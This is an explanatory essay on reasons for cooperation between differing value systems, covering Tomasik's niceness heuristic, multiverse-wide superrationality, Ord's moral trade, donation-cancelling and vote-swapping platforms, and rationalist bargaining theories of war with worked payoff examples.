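# Why help other value systems? Ordinary reasons for cooperation and what multiverse-wide cooperation adds

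## Helping aims you do not share

A value system, as used here, is what a person or group wants the world to be like. It includes aims beyond their own welfare. They may want fewer animals to suffer, for example, or a dying language to survive. People with different value systems compete for money, attention and political power, but they often have reason to help advance one another's aims, even aims they don't care about. Most of these reasons are familiar from trade and politics. A much less familiar one depends on the universe being very large and containing many reasoners who think alike.

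Helping a value system is different from helping the person who holds it. Buying lunch for an anti-whaling campaigner helps her but does nothing for whales. Oesterheld applies this distinction to the cooperation he proposes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Participants must care at least to some extent about states of the world, not only about their own state of mind or conduct, because otherwise someone far away could do nothing for them.

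A person might help advance an aim she does not share because she still gives it some weight, because she expects something in return, or because her choice is evidence about what others will choose.

A person can give an aim some weight without being enthusiastic about it. A preference utilitarian, who thinks it good in itself that people get what they want, has a reason to respect a wish she finds pointless. So does someone who is unsure of her own moral views, because others holding a view is some evidence that she would come to hold it after more thought. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, mentions both reasons in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, an English charity with the same concern.

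You can help people pursue aims you have no sympathy for because you expect something in return. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, for example, Tomasik (2013) has strong reservations about human colonization of space, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they will keep safeguards against future suffering. Oesterheld gives the bleaker example of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves as a good Catholic because the people around her punish anyone who does not, though her goals stay the same. Both are examples of causal cooperation, which benefits you because others observe what you do and respond to it.

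Your decision can be evidence about someone else's even if she never responds to it. Suppose she reasons as you do and faces the same sort of choice in a place you can never reach. Your decision cannot affect hers, but if you find yourself helping, you have more reason to expect that she helps too. Decisions related in this way are called correlated decisions.

The ordinary reasons for helping are caring about the aim and expecting something in return. Both would hold in a small universe and among people whose decisions were unrelated. When nobody is watching and nobody could repay the help, someone who cares about the aim still has her reason, but someone who was counting on a return has lost most of hers, apart from the risk that the secret gets out. If her choice was evidence about the choices of distant people like her, it still is, because they were never watching.

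### The Emacs and Vi fair

Tomasik uses a deliberately silly example to show why help needs a reason at all. A university is hosting an Effective Altruism Fair, where people with different ideas about how to do the most good present their work. One club promotes the text editor Emacs, and another promotes Vi, a rival editor that the Emacs club considers harmful to the world. Each club has to decide how much effort to put into running the event as a whole (publicity, tables and refreshments) and how much to put into its own booth.

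An hour of general organising by either club draws in new visitors, of whom 10 sign up for the Emacs mailing list and 10 for the Vi list. An hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 signups and the other club none. The Emacs club counts each Vi signup as a loss equal to half an Emacs signup. To the Emacs club, an hour of organising is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5 and an hour on its booth is worth 15, so the booth is the better choice on a plain comparison of value per hour.

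The Vi club is doing the same sum with the roles swapped. Let each club have one hour to give:

- If both organise, each list gets 10 signups from each club's hour, 20 in all. Subtract half of the rival's 20, and each club's payoff is 10.
- If both work on their booths, each list gets 15. Subtract 7.5, and each club's payoff is 7.5.
- If the Emacs club organises while the Vi club works on its booth, Emacs gets 10 signups and Vi gets 10 + 15 = 25. The Emacs club's payoff is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, and the Vi club's is 25 − 5 = 20.

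With the Emacs club's payoff first in each cell, the whole game looks like this:

| | Vi club organises | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs club organises** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs club works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The Emacs club does better by staying at its booth, whatever the Vi club does. It gets 20 instead of 10 if the Vi club leaves its booth, and 7.5 instead of −2.5 if the Vi club stays. The same is true for the Vi club, so both stay and get 7.5, though both would have gotten 10 if they had both left.

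Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Here, organising is cooperating and working on the booth is defecting. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when each player ranks the outcomes in a particular order, which Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. The best outcome is to defect while the other player cooperates (worth 20 at the fair), followed by mutual cooperation (10), mutual defection (7.5), and cooperating while the other defects (−2.5).

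When the Emacs club moves its hour from the booth to organising, it loses 5 of its own signups and the Vi club gains 10. The Emacs club minds each Vi signup half as much as losing one of its own, so it is worse off by 5 + 5 = 10. The Vi club gains 10 signups and counts the Emacs club's loss of 5 at half weight, so it is better off by 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. Neither figure depends on what the Vi club does with its own hour. A club that both gives and receives help therefore loses 10 and gains 12.5 by its own standard, so its gain from trade, compared with neither club helping, is 2.5.

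The mutual dislike reduces this gain but does not necessarily eliminate it. Counting only signups, a club that helps loses 5 and the other club gains 10. If each club counts a rival's signup as a loss of *w*, helping leaves the helper 5 + 10*w* worse off and the other club 10 + 5*w* better off, so mutual help leaves each club 5 − 5*w* better off than mutual neglect. This gain is 2.5 at *w* = 1/2 and zero at *w* = 1, where a club minds a rival's new member as much as it would welcome its own.

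Even when *w* is one half, organising is worthwhile for the Emacs club only if it makes the Vi club's help more likely by over 80 percentage points, since 10 is four-fifths of 12.5. The same threshold applies whether the link between the two decisions is causal (the Vi club sees the help and returns it) or evidential (the two clubs think so alike that one club's choice is good evidence of the other's).

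Tomasik grants that people disagree about whether defecting is rational in a one-time game, but he argues that most interactions in life are repeated. For example, the fair may be held again next year, and the Vi club will remember an earlier defection.

### Tomasik's heuristic

Tomasik concludes that you should help another value system when you can help it significantly while giving up little yourself, and that you should forgo a small benefit when taking it would do another value system significant harm. This advice applies more strongly the more powerful the other value system is. Tomasik also advises that you stop helping if the groups championing that value system are defecting against you.

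The heuristic is more cautious than the fair example might suggest. When a club gives an hour of organising, it loses four-fifths of what the receiver gains. That is not a small loss, so an Emacs club that followed the advice exactly could stay at its own booth. The advice fits better when a small loss to the giver brings the receiver a large gain, such as telling a rival group about a grant deadline it has overlooked, or moving your rally off the day of its big march.

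Tomasik supports this heuristic with several arguments that he calls weak. Most of them are about getting something in return. Groups meet again, so a group that slights another today may suffer for it later. People feel grateful and indebted, often even when they have nothing more to gain. Reputations for fair-mindedness spread. Helping others strengthens a norm of cooperation that benefits everyone, while neglecting them weakens it. Tolerance between groups also contributes very slightly to international peace, where the stakes are very high. He adds that the heuristic strikes most people as common sense, which seems to me more like evidence that the policy works than a separate reason for it. He also lists utilitarianism and moral uncertainty but relies on neither, because he thinks that animals and future generations vastly outweigh present-day humans in direct value, and that the other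 arguments are strong enough without moral uncertainty. The last argument is superrationality, in a section that Oesterheld wrote.

### Superrationality and its short history

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for cooperating because agents who reason as you do will probably reach the same decision. In his section of the essay, Oesterheld acknowledges that most people on Earth are probably too different from one another for this to matter much between them. But a large enough universe probably contains many agents who think about such decisions exactly as you do and want different things. If you promote their values here, that is evidence that they will promote yours where they are.

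The ideas behind multiverse-wide cooperation existed separately before they were combined. Philosophers had discussed the basic argument for superrationality before Hofstadter named it, and Oesterheld credits Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) with the most extensive treatment he knows. Drescher also discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics there, but he does not connect the two. In essays of July 2013 and January 2014, Tomasik argued for compromise and niceness largely on ordinary grounds. The 2014 essay's section on superrationality cites Oesterheld's 2017 paper, so at least the present version of that section was written later.

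Oesterheld came to the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. Oesterheld published his paper in August 2017 and called the proposal multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). He uses "multiverse" for any universe big enough to hold a great many agents, including one that is simply infinite in space. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the idea as a bargaining problem and uses the current term, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), mentioning MSR only in a footnote.

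Work on multiverse-wide cooperation has continued. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a running list of work on the subject, includes eight pieces that Lukas Finnveden published in 2023 and a 2024 explainer by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred. But the center now says on that page that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". According to its *About us* page, it focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

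A change of priorities at one charity is weak evidence about whether the argument works, but there are also more direct reasons to doubt it. DiGiovanni (2025) suggests in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' decisions may correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not. If he is right, an agent's decision is evidence mostly about the decisions of agents with the same values, who have little to trade with it.

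### What is left for superrationality to add

Someone who accepts the argument for multiverse-wide cooperation can still ask what it adds to the ordinary reasons for cooperating. Oesterheld thinks that causal cooperation matters more than superrational cooperation on Earth, where people deal with one another repeatedly and can respond to what others do. He argues that sufficiently smart people can cooperate strongly without invoking superrationality. Gloor partly agrees in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, which introduces the idea. He describes a minimal version of multiverse-wide cooperation as all-out ordinary cooperation with the value systems we already know, which seems much like a stronger version of Tomasik's heuristic.

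Gloor acknowledges many other reasons to be nice, none of which depend on aliens or infinite worlds. He writes that the superrational reason is special mostly because it supports taking other superrationalists' values into account "maximally and without worries of getting exploited". Tomasik's advice is more limited on both points. He advises helping when it requires little sacrifice and stopping when the other side defects, because a helper can be exploited, as in the fair example, where a club that helps alone ends up with −2.5.

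## Trade and compromise between value systems

The simplest way to avoid helping without getting help in return is to agree on an exchange beforehand. Two groups can do this even if neither cares about the other's aims, as long as some arrangement gets both of them more of what they want. Such arrangements often exist because people have different skills and need different resources, and because most people care more about getting some of what they want than about getting all of it.

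### Differences in skill and in needs

Suppose two campaigners, Anna and Ben, each have ten working days. Anna wants to get hens out of cages and Ben wants to save a dying language, and neither cares about the other's cause. In a day, Anna can free 30 hens or record 6 hours of speech from the last native speakers, while Ben can free 20 hens or record 2 hours. If each works only for their own cause, they free 300 hens and record 20 hours of speech. If Ben instead spends all ten days on hens, and Anna spends six days on hens and four on recording, they free 380 hens and record 24 hours.

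Anna gains from Ben's help even though she is better than him at both jobs. Every hour she records means 5 fewer hens freed, while every hour he records means 10 fewer, so she gives up less to record and he gives up less to free hens. Economists say that the person who gives up less to do a job has a comparative advantage in it. Here each person's comparative advantage lies in the other's cause, so both causes do better when the two campaigners swap some of their work. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes a similar everyday arrangement, in which a donor pays a charity's staff to do good work they would not otherwise have done, often more efficiently than the donor could.

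People can also gain by swapping resources, without doing any work for each other. Tomasik imagines two factions competing for control of the reachable universe. One wants to fill it with flourishing simulated minds and needs stars to power them. The other wants paperclips and needs planets for the iron and carbon. If both are risk-neutral, meaning that they value an even chance of everything as much as half of everything, they can bargain as though each already owned half. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets, and each faction values a unit of the resource it needs at 3 and a unit of the other at 1. Owning 50 stars and 50 planets is worth 150 + 50 = 200 to each faction. If one takes all the stars and the other all the planets, each gets a value of 300.

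### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example is a compromise over a single issue. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will shape the future alone. They are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Each values total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

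Suppose the welfarists instead agree to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, and to choose the ones the ecologists will miss least. They remove insects where large animals don't depend on them, keep some of every species, and supply robots or simulated animals that do not suffer. This outcome is worth 60 to the welfarists. The ecologists care more about diversity and about big, majestic creatures than about the number of termites, so Tomasik supposes it is still worth about 60 to them. Each side now gets about 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

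The second 60 is a guess, but the reason for expecting something above 50 is quite general. Plot the welfarists' value on one axis and the ecologists' on the other. If the welfarists win the race with probability *p*, the sides expect 100*p* and 100(1 − *p*), so every possible balance of power lies on a straight line from total victory for one to total victory for the other. Compromises can do better than that line if the sides make the cheapest concessions first. Tomasik illustrates this with the formula

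*E* = 100 − *A*²/100,

where *A* is what the welfarists get and *E* is the most the ecologists can have at the same time. The welfarists' first 10 points cost the ecologists only 1 point, since nobody misses those insects much. Going from 80 to 90 costs them 17. The resulting curve bulges outward, above the straight line, and mathematicians call such a curve concave.

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get, on the line for fighting | Ecologists get, on the curve for compromise |
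|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 40 | 64 |
| 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 |
| 70 | 30 | 51 |

Any compromise on the curve that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 70.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as an even race would. The sides do equally well at 61.8. The compromise they reach depends on how they bargain, and a side with better odds in the race can hold out for more.

The more a side's returns diminish, the more it gains from certainty. If a group's value is the square root of the share of resources it controls, half of everything is worth about 0.71 to it, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 0.5. Such a group is risk-averse, and two such groups can gain from a sure split even if they need exactly the same resources and have nothing to swap.

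Tomasik compares this to insurance. One of his examples is an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself, with perhaps a few backups, and has little use for a galaxy. Suppose she has a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything, and a ten-millionth of the universe would be plenty for her copy. If a stronger rival guarantees her that much in return for her dropping out, she goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The rival gives up only a tenth of the resources she would have won on average. Similarly, a homeowner pays an insurer more than her average loss to avoid a ruinous one. Both sides gain from these deals even if the insurer and the egoist's rival are not risk-averse.

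### Moral trade

Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" when differences between people's moral views make it possible. He excludes cases such as two charities swapping a car for a website redesign, since they could do that even if their moral views were identical.

In the first example in Toby Ord's "Moral Trade", Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul does not think animals matter morally, but by changing his diet he gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year. She would not give 1% for that reason alone, but is delighted to roughly double her impact on animal suffering. Each makes a small personal sacrifice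 and thinks the world is better for it.

In Ord's other main example, the two people disagree outright. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out, and that both of them like Oxfam. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

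Rebecca and Christopher do not have to agree that the two campaigns are equally effective. Ord considers a case where each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then believes that the two gifts together would help her cause as much as an unopposed gift of $500. Under the deal, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar to her campaign. Even if she thought Christopher's gift would achieve nothing, she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam were worth more than half a dollar to her campaign. So both can have reason to accept the deal even if each is very overconfident about their own side, provided they value gifts to Oxfam highly enough.

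Each party must prefer the proposed deal to the default, which is what they would do without a deal. Ord shows that this is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose two people could get far more done on a free Sunday by teaming up, but each thinks that helping with the other's project is slightly less worthwhile than working alone on their own. Neither will simply join the other. But they could flip a coin to decide whose project to work on, or they could choose one project and its owner could redirect some of her donations to her partner's favourite charity. Both may prefer one of these arrangements to working apart.

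They also need to trust each other in two ways. First, Victoria has to believe that Paul is not eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends may take each other's word. Strangers could exchange receipts once a year, or put money into escrow, where a third party holds it and whoever breaks the deal loses it.

Counterfactual trust is harder to establish, because Victoria has to believe that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal, and Paul has to believe that Victoria would not have raised her donations anyway. No contract can settle this, and Paul himself may not know whether he would still have been eating meat in three years' time. Ord therefore expects moral trade to work best over short periods and between people who know each other's character. He also notes that moral trade could give someone who thinks animals don't matter an unpleasant incentive to start eating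 meat, in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

A moral trade can also make the world worse by the standards of people outside it. Ord doubts that these harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views took part. That condition is demanding, because people with little to offer will make few trades.

### Attempts to cancel donations

Ord suggested in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates could cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause both support. Tomasik, who quotes the suggestion, had not heard of any organisation doing this and offers several possible reasons. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or the less effective side may not want to admit that a fair exchange rate isn't one to one. Opposing charities may not cancel each other out, since Planned Parenthood, for instance, provides medical services and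 also lobbies. Donors may also give partly to show which side they are on.

Several people have since tried to build such a system. Repledge, a website Ord describes, planned to let Republican and Democratic supporters cancel out each other's donations before the 2012 US presidential election, but it closed before anyone could trade. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, for legal advice, and the commissioners tied 3–3. The FEC later approved a version for the 2016 election in *AO 2015-08* (2015). Under that plan, if supporters pledged $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, $1,400 would go to charities and the first candidate would receive the remaining $300.

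Legal permission did not make the idea popular. Neyman (2020), in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, proposed much the same system, which he and two students later called Pact. His follow-up, *Status update*, reports that they had sent about 2,000 emails to campaign donors and received five survey replies, all from Democrats. Three were interested in using the platform. The team estimated that for this kind of outreach to be worthwhile, one recipient in 400 had to be interested and willing to hear from them again, and they had found one in 2,000. Little can be inferred about demand from so few replies. Cold emails are also a poor way to win trust, which mattered because campaign consultants had warned the team that donors would worry about the platform stealing their money. Pact eventually ended, mostly because it was nobody's first priority, according to Neyman's comment on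 *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a discussion of a later platform with the same design.

Another commenter there raises a more fundamental problem. If each party's donors pledged $1 billion to such a platform, all of it would go to charity. A donor who then gave $1 million directly to her own party would have paid for the only advertising in the election. The more money the platform cancels, the more tempting it becomes to give outside it. Unlike a deal between Rebecca and Christopher, which binds both of them, a platform binds only the people who join.

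DuelGood, a nonprofit that redirects donations for opposing causes to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, has run into the problem of counterfactual trust. When its founders asked for criticism in *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*, a reader pointed out that someone who already planned to give to GiveWell's charities could pose as a gun rights donor. Her money would still go to those charities, and she would also stop a donation to gun control. Another commenter added that such people have more reason to join than honest donors do, because they give up nothing.

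An honest donor can benefit from matching on average even if some donors are impostors. Suppose she values a dollar to her own campaign at 1, a dollar to the opposing campaign at −1, and a dollar to the shared charity at *v*. If she is matched with an honest opponent, she gains 2*v*, because two dollars that would have cancelled out both go to charity. If she is matched with an impostor, she loses 1 − *v*, because her own dollar moves to the charity and nothing else changes. She loses on average if the share of impostors exceeds 2*v*/(1 + *v*), which is 40% when *v* is a quarter. But as honest donors leave, the share of impostors rises for those who stay.

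The second commenter proposed a partial fix in which DuelGood would take the money up front and send it to the donor's stated cause if it found no match. An impostor would then risk funding a cause she did not want to fund. But he noted that donors could get around this. For example, someone who planned to give $500 to each of two charities could put $500 into DuelGood, see where it went, and give the other $500 to the other charity. The founders had no complete solution and said they would warn donors about the problem.

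### Vote swapping

Voters have had more success than donors. Legislators routinely trade votes. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who supports several of the government's bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. Ordinary voters have tried something similar in US presidential elections since 2000. That year, some swing-state supporters of the Green candidate Ralph Nader, who preferred the Democrat Al Gore to George W. Bush, agreed to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Each swap gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result and left Nader's national total unchanged, which mattered because he needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding at the next election. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that such swaps were legal.

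In 2016, a site called Trump Traders paired third-party supporters in swing states who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump with Clinton supporters in safe states, so that they could swap votes. It had matched 40,000 voters by the day before the election, according to its co-founder in Fortune (2016). In *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, Alexander Coppock (2018) called the swaps puzzling, because a third-party supporter willing to vote for Clinton in a swap should probably be willing to do so without one. For his experiment, the site matched some third-party supporters at random and left others unmatched. In the matched group, 57% reported voting for Clinton, compared with 25% of the unmatched group.

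This is the best evidence that moral trade between strangers can change what people do. It also gives figures for Ord's two kinds of trust. A quarter of these voters would apparently have voted for Clinton anyway, and over two-fifths of those with a partner did not report voting for her, so it took about three matches to produce one extra Clinton vote. For a Clinton supporter in California, trading three safe-state votes for one in a swing state may still have been worthwhile, because another Clinton vote in California was very unlikely to change the result.

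A smaller 2016 platform, Make Mine Count, had similar returns. According to *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*, 2,319 people created accounts and the platform matched 610 of them, which produced an estimated 132 swing-state votes for Clinton. That is a little over two votes for every five pairs, before subtracting votes from people who would have voted for her anyway.

By 2024, swing-state voters were being offered more votes in return for their own. The Intercept (2024) reported that a campaign with more than 8,000 supporters was pairing each swing-state voter for Kamala Harris with two safe-state voters who would support someone else. The organiser told Votebeat (2024) that the scheme "relied entirely on promises". There is little else to rely on, because ballots are secret. The British site Swap My Vote sends users a link for telling their partners that they have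 voted, but the partners still can't check whom they voted for.

### When trade fails

Some agents would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines one who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter in the universe, a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

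But even this agent would give up the gamble for a guaranteed share of more than about 71% of the matter, since 0.71² is about one half. If its rival is the risk-averse group described earlier, whose value is the square root of its share, the rival would accept anything above 25%. Both would therefore prefer a split of 72 to 28 to the gamble. Two agents who both value the square of their resources cannot make such a deal, because each would demand about 71%. They could still agree to toss a coin for everything, which would at least avoid a fight.

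If two parties want exactly opposite things, any gain to one is an equal loss to the other, so they have nothing to trade. The Emacs and Vi clubs were in this position when each minded a rival's signup as much as it valued its own. Rebecca and Christopher are just as opposed about guns, but they can trade because they agree about Oxfam. Superrationality does not help when opposition is complete, because it offers another way to reach a bargain and no bargain would benefit both parties.

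Value systems that compete for the same resources can also have little to gain from compromise. A risk-neutral paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser is indifferent between a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of all of them. But Tomasik notes that a small overlap in values changes this. If someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips, the staple maximiser can offer to make these staples in return for a larger share of the resources.

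In other cases a deal is possible, but one side finds the offer insulting. People treat some values as sacred, and Tomasik cites research suggesting that offering them money to compromise on such a value makes them less willing to compromise. Examples include abortion, holy land and even Iran's nuclear programme. People are more open to giving way on one sacred value in return for a concession on another. This may favour Ord's examples, where Rebecca gets a donation to Oxfam rather than a cheque. Ord suggests that a special currency, good only for buying moral services, might ease the discomfort.

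The most serious difficulty is making people keep their word. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, a person should break a moral trade if nobody could enforce it and her reputation would not suffer. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a safer partner. In the race to control the future that Tomasik describes, the loser could end up helpless, so a compromise is worth little to either side unless something will still hold the winner to it.

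Distance makes this worse. Tomasik considers factions spread across a supercluster of galaxies 110 million light-years wide, where one round of negotiation at the centre would take 110 million years. They could send inspectors to check compliance, but cheaters could destroy the inspectors. He thinks it would work better to settle the terms before anyone leaves Earth and to give every galaxy a mix of factions strong enough to keep one another in check. Even then, if one faction wiped out another in a remote galaxy, the victim's allies elsewhere might never find out, or might be unable to respond.

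## Avoiding conflict and holding coalitions together

Two groups can have reason to accommodate each other even if they have nothing to trade. If they fight over something they both want, the fight harms both, and they could avoid that harm by each accepting roughly what they expect to get from fighting. Tomasik's example is a pair of evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. They could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. Groups that fight with lawsuits, lobbying or election campaigns could save money in the same way.

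### Settlements that beat fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that war will bring them losses. He thought the harder question was why the two governments don't find a settlement they would both prefer, and that many earlier explanations had missed it when they gave reasons why war might look attractive to a government.

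Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40, which means the first side gets between 40 and 60. In Fearon's example, fighting costs each side 20, and the range is 30 to 70.

More generally, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the costs of fighting to A and B as fractions of the prize. A prefers to settle if its share is above *p* − *c*ₐ, and B prefers to settle if A's share is below *p* + *c*ᵦ. The range between them is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever fighting is costly to at least one side. The range shifts with the balance of power. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the costs are still 10 each, both sides prefer a settlement that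 gives A between 70 and 90.

Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so a group that cares intensely about an issue has low costs in this sense even if it expects heavy losses, and it will hold out for more. If both sides dislike risk, the range of settlements they both prefer to fighting is wider, and it then exists even when fighting has no costs. The model does not determine where in that range they will settle, but a side that can make a final offer can take nearly all of what the two sides save by not fighting.

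Unlike Anna and Ben, the two sides here may have identical skills and want the same prize. Their only gain is the 20 they don't waste. As with the Emacs and Vi clubs, that gain disappears if each side enjoys the other's losses as much as it minds its own.

### Bluffing

Two sides can miss a good settlement because each is too confident of winning. Suppose they are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and expects to lose 10 by fighting. Fighting then seems worth 60 to each side, and no division of the prize can give both that much. A rational side should doubt its own estimate, because its opponent's confidence suggests that the opponent knows something it doesn't. Both sides would benefit from comparing what they know.

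But each side also wants good terms. If a side can get a better offer by threatening to fight, it will do so whether or not it would actually fight, so the other side learns nothing from the threat. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders gave such warnings little weight.

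Revealing the truth can also be dangerous. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew much more about its own forces than Russia did. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

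A side that is unsure of its opponent may even choose to risk a war. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and are evenly matched, so each expects 50 from a fight, minus its losses from fighting. A would lose 10, but it doesn't know whether B would lose 10 or 45 and thinks the two equally likely. A can safely demand 59, since this leaves B with 41 and B expects at most 40 from fighting. If A demands 90 instead, B gives in if its losses would be 45 and fights if they would be 10. A then gets either 90 or 40, which averages 65, so it does better with the larger demand even though this leads to a fight half the time.

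B could try to prove it is willing to fight by doing something a weaker or less determined side would not risk, such as mobilising its army. Fearon points out that these signals work partly because they make war more likely.

Bluffing seems a better explanation of how wars begin than of why they last. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know a good deal about one another. He also thinks bluffing is a strange explanation for Britain's decision to go to war in 1939. As British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, they became less willing to give it to him. Their decision to fight did not come from misjudging how much it would take to satisfy him.

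### Promises that will not be kept

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. The stronger it gets, the better the terms it can demand, and nobody can make it honour an earlier promise to ask for less. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, it may do this to avoid having to accept bad terms in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later.

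In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned this problem into a game that people in Nanjing played for money. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner gets all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

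Fighting immediately is worth 16 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer all 10 tokens in the first stage and promise a few more in the second. But by then a fight is worth only 6 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player, who already has 10 and would lose them by fighting, so the rising player can safely break the promise. Since 10 is less than 11, the declining player should fight at the start, which leaves the rising player with an average loss of 1 token. Both would have preferred a split of 12 and 8.

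In the original game, declining players started a first-stage fight 57% of the time. When the experimenters cut their first-stage chance of winning to 70%, an immediate fight was worth only 9 tokens, which the rising player could match, and declining players fought 41% of the time. When the rising player's promises were binding, declining players fought 44% of the time. In theory, every declining player should have fought in the original game and none in the other two. Being unable to make a binding promise did lead to more fighting, but the effect was far smaller than the theory implies, partly because rising players who could make binding promises offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of cases. Even when they offered enough, declining players fought almost a third of the time.

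*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) compared this cause of conflict with private information in another set of laboratory experiments. The commitment problem sharply increased fighting, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports Powell's emphasis on broken promises, though it does not show that bluffing is harmless when the balance of power is steady.

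It is less clear whether a longer relationship helps. Abbink and colleagues found less fighting when the same two people played their game repeatedly in the same roles. But Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found that a higher chance of continued play led to more wasteful outcomes when bargaining strength was changing. These results can both be right because the balance of power in Abbink and colleagues' game returned to its starting point every round, so a player could reward restraint in the next one. If the shift in power is permanent, a longer future means the side that lost power spends more time under worse terms.

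Small movements that expect to grow face this problem too. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could become much larger, so he would not settle early in return for small concessions. Its opponents could make the same forecast and conclude that they should defeat it now. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. A growing movement might likewise offer its opponents a lasting veto over some decisions.

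Promises can also fail when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two otherwise evenly matched sides are disputing a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each has a 65% chance of winning when it attacks without warning, a surprise attack is worth 65 − 10 = 55 to either side, and no division of the prize gives both sides 55. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not solve their problem, because a gunslinger who trusts the other too much may be killed before they meet again.

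A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A political party might refuse a small change to the voting rules for the same reason, even if it would happily make a much larger concession in money to avoid a fight.

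### Prizes that cannot be divided

Two sides may go to war over something they can't divide if neither will accept losing it. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, for example, led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes can cause war but doubts that they are often the real cause, because the sides can pay compensation, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

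Powell argues that fights over indivisible prizes are another case of people not keeping their promises. Fighting for the throne and tossing a coin for it both give each side an even chance, but fighting leaves each side 10 worse off. Both should therefore prefer the coin, but the loser could then reject the result and fight, since fighting is still worth 40 to it and giving up is worth nothing. Similarly, arbitration saves the parties to a contract dispute the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

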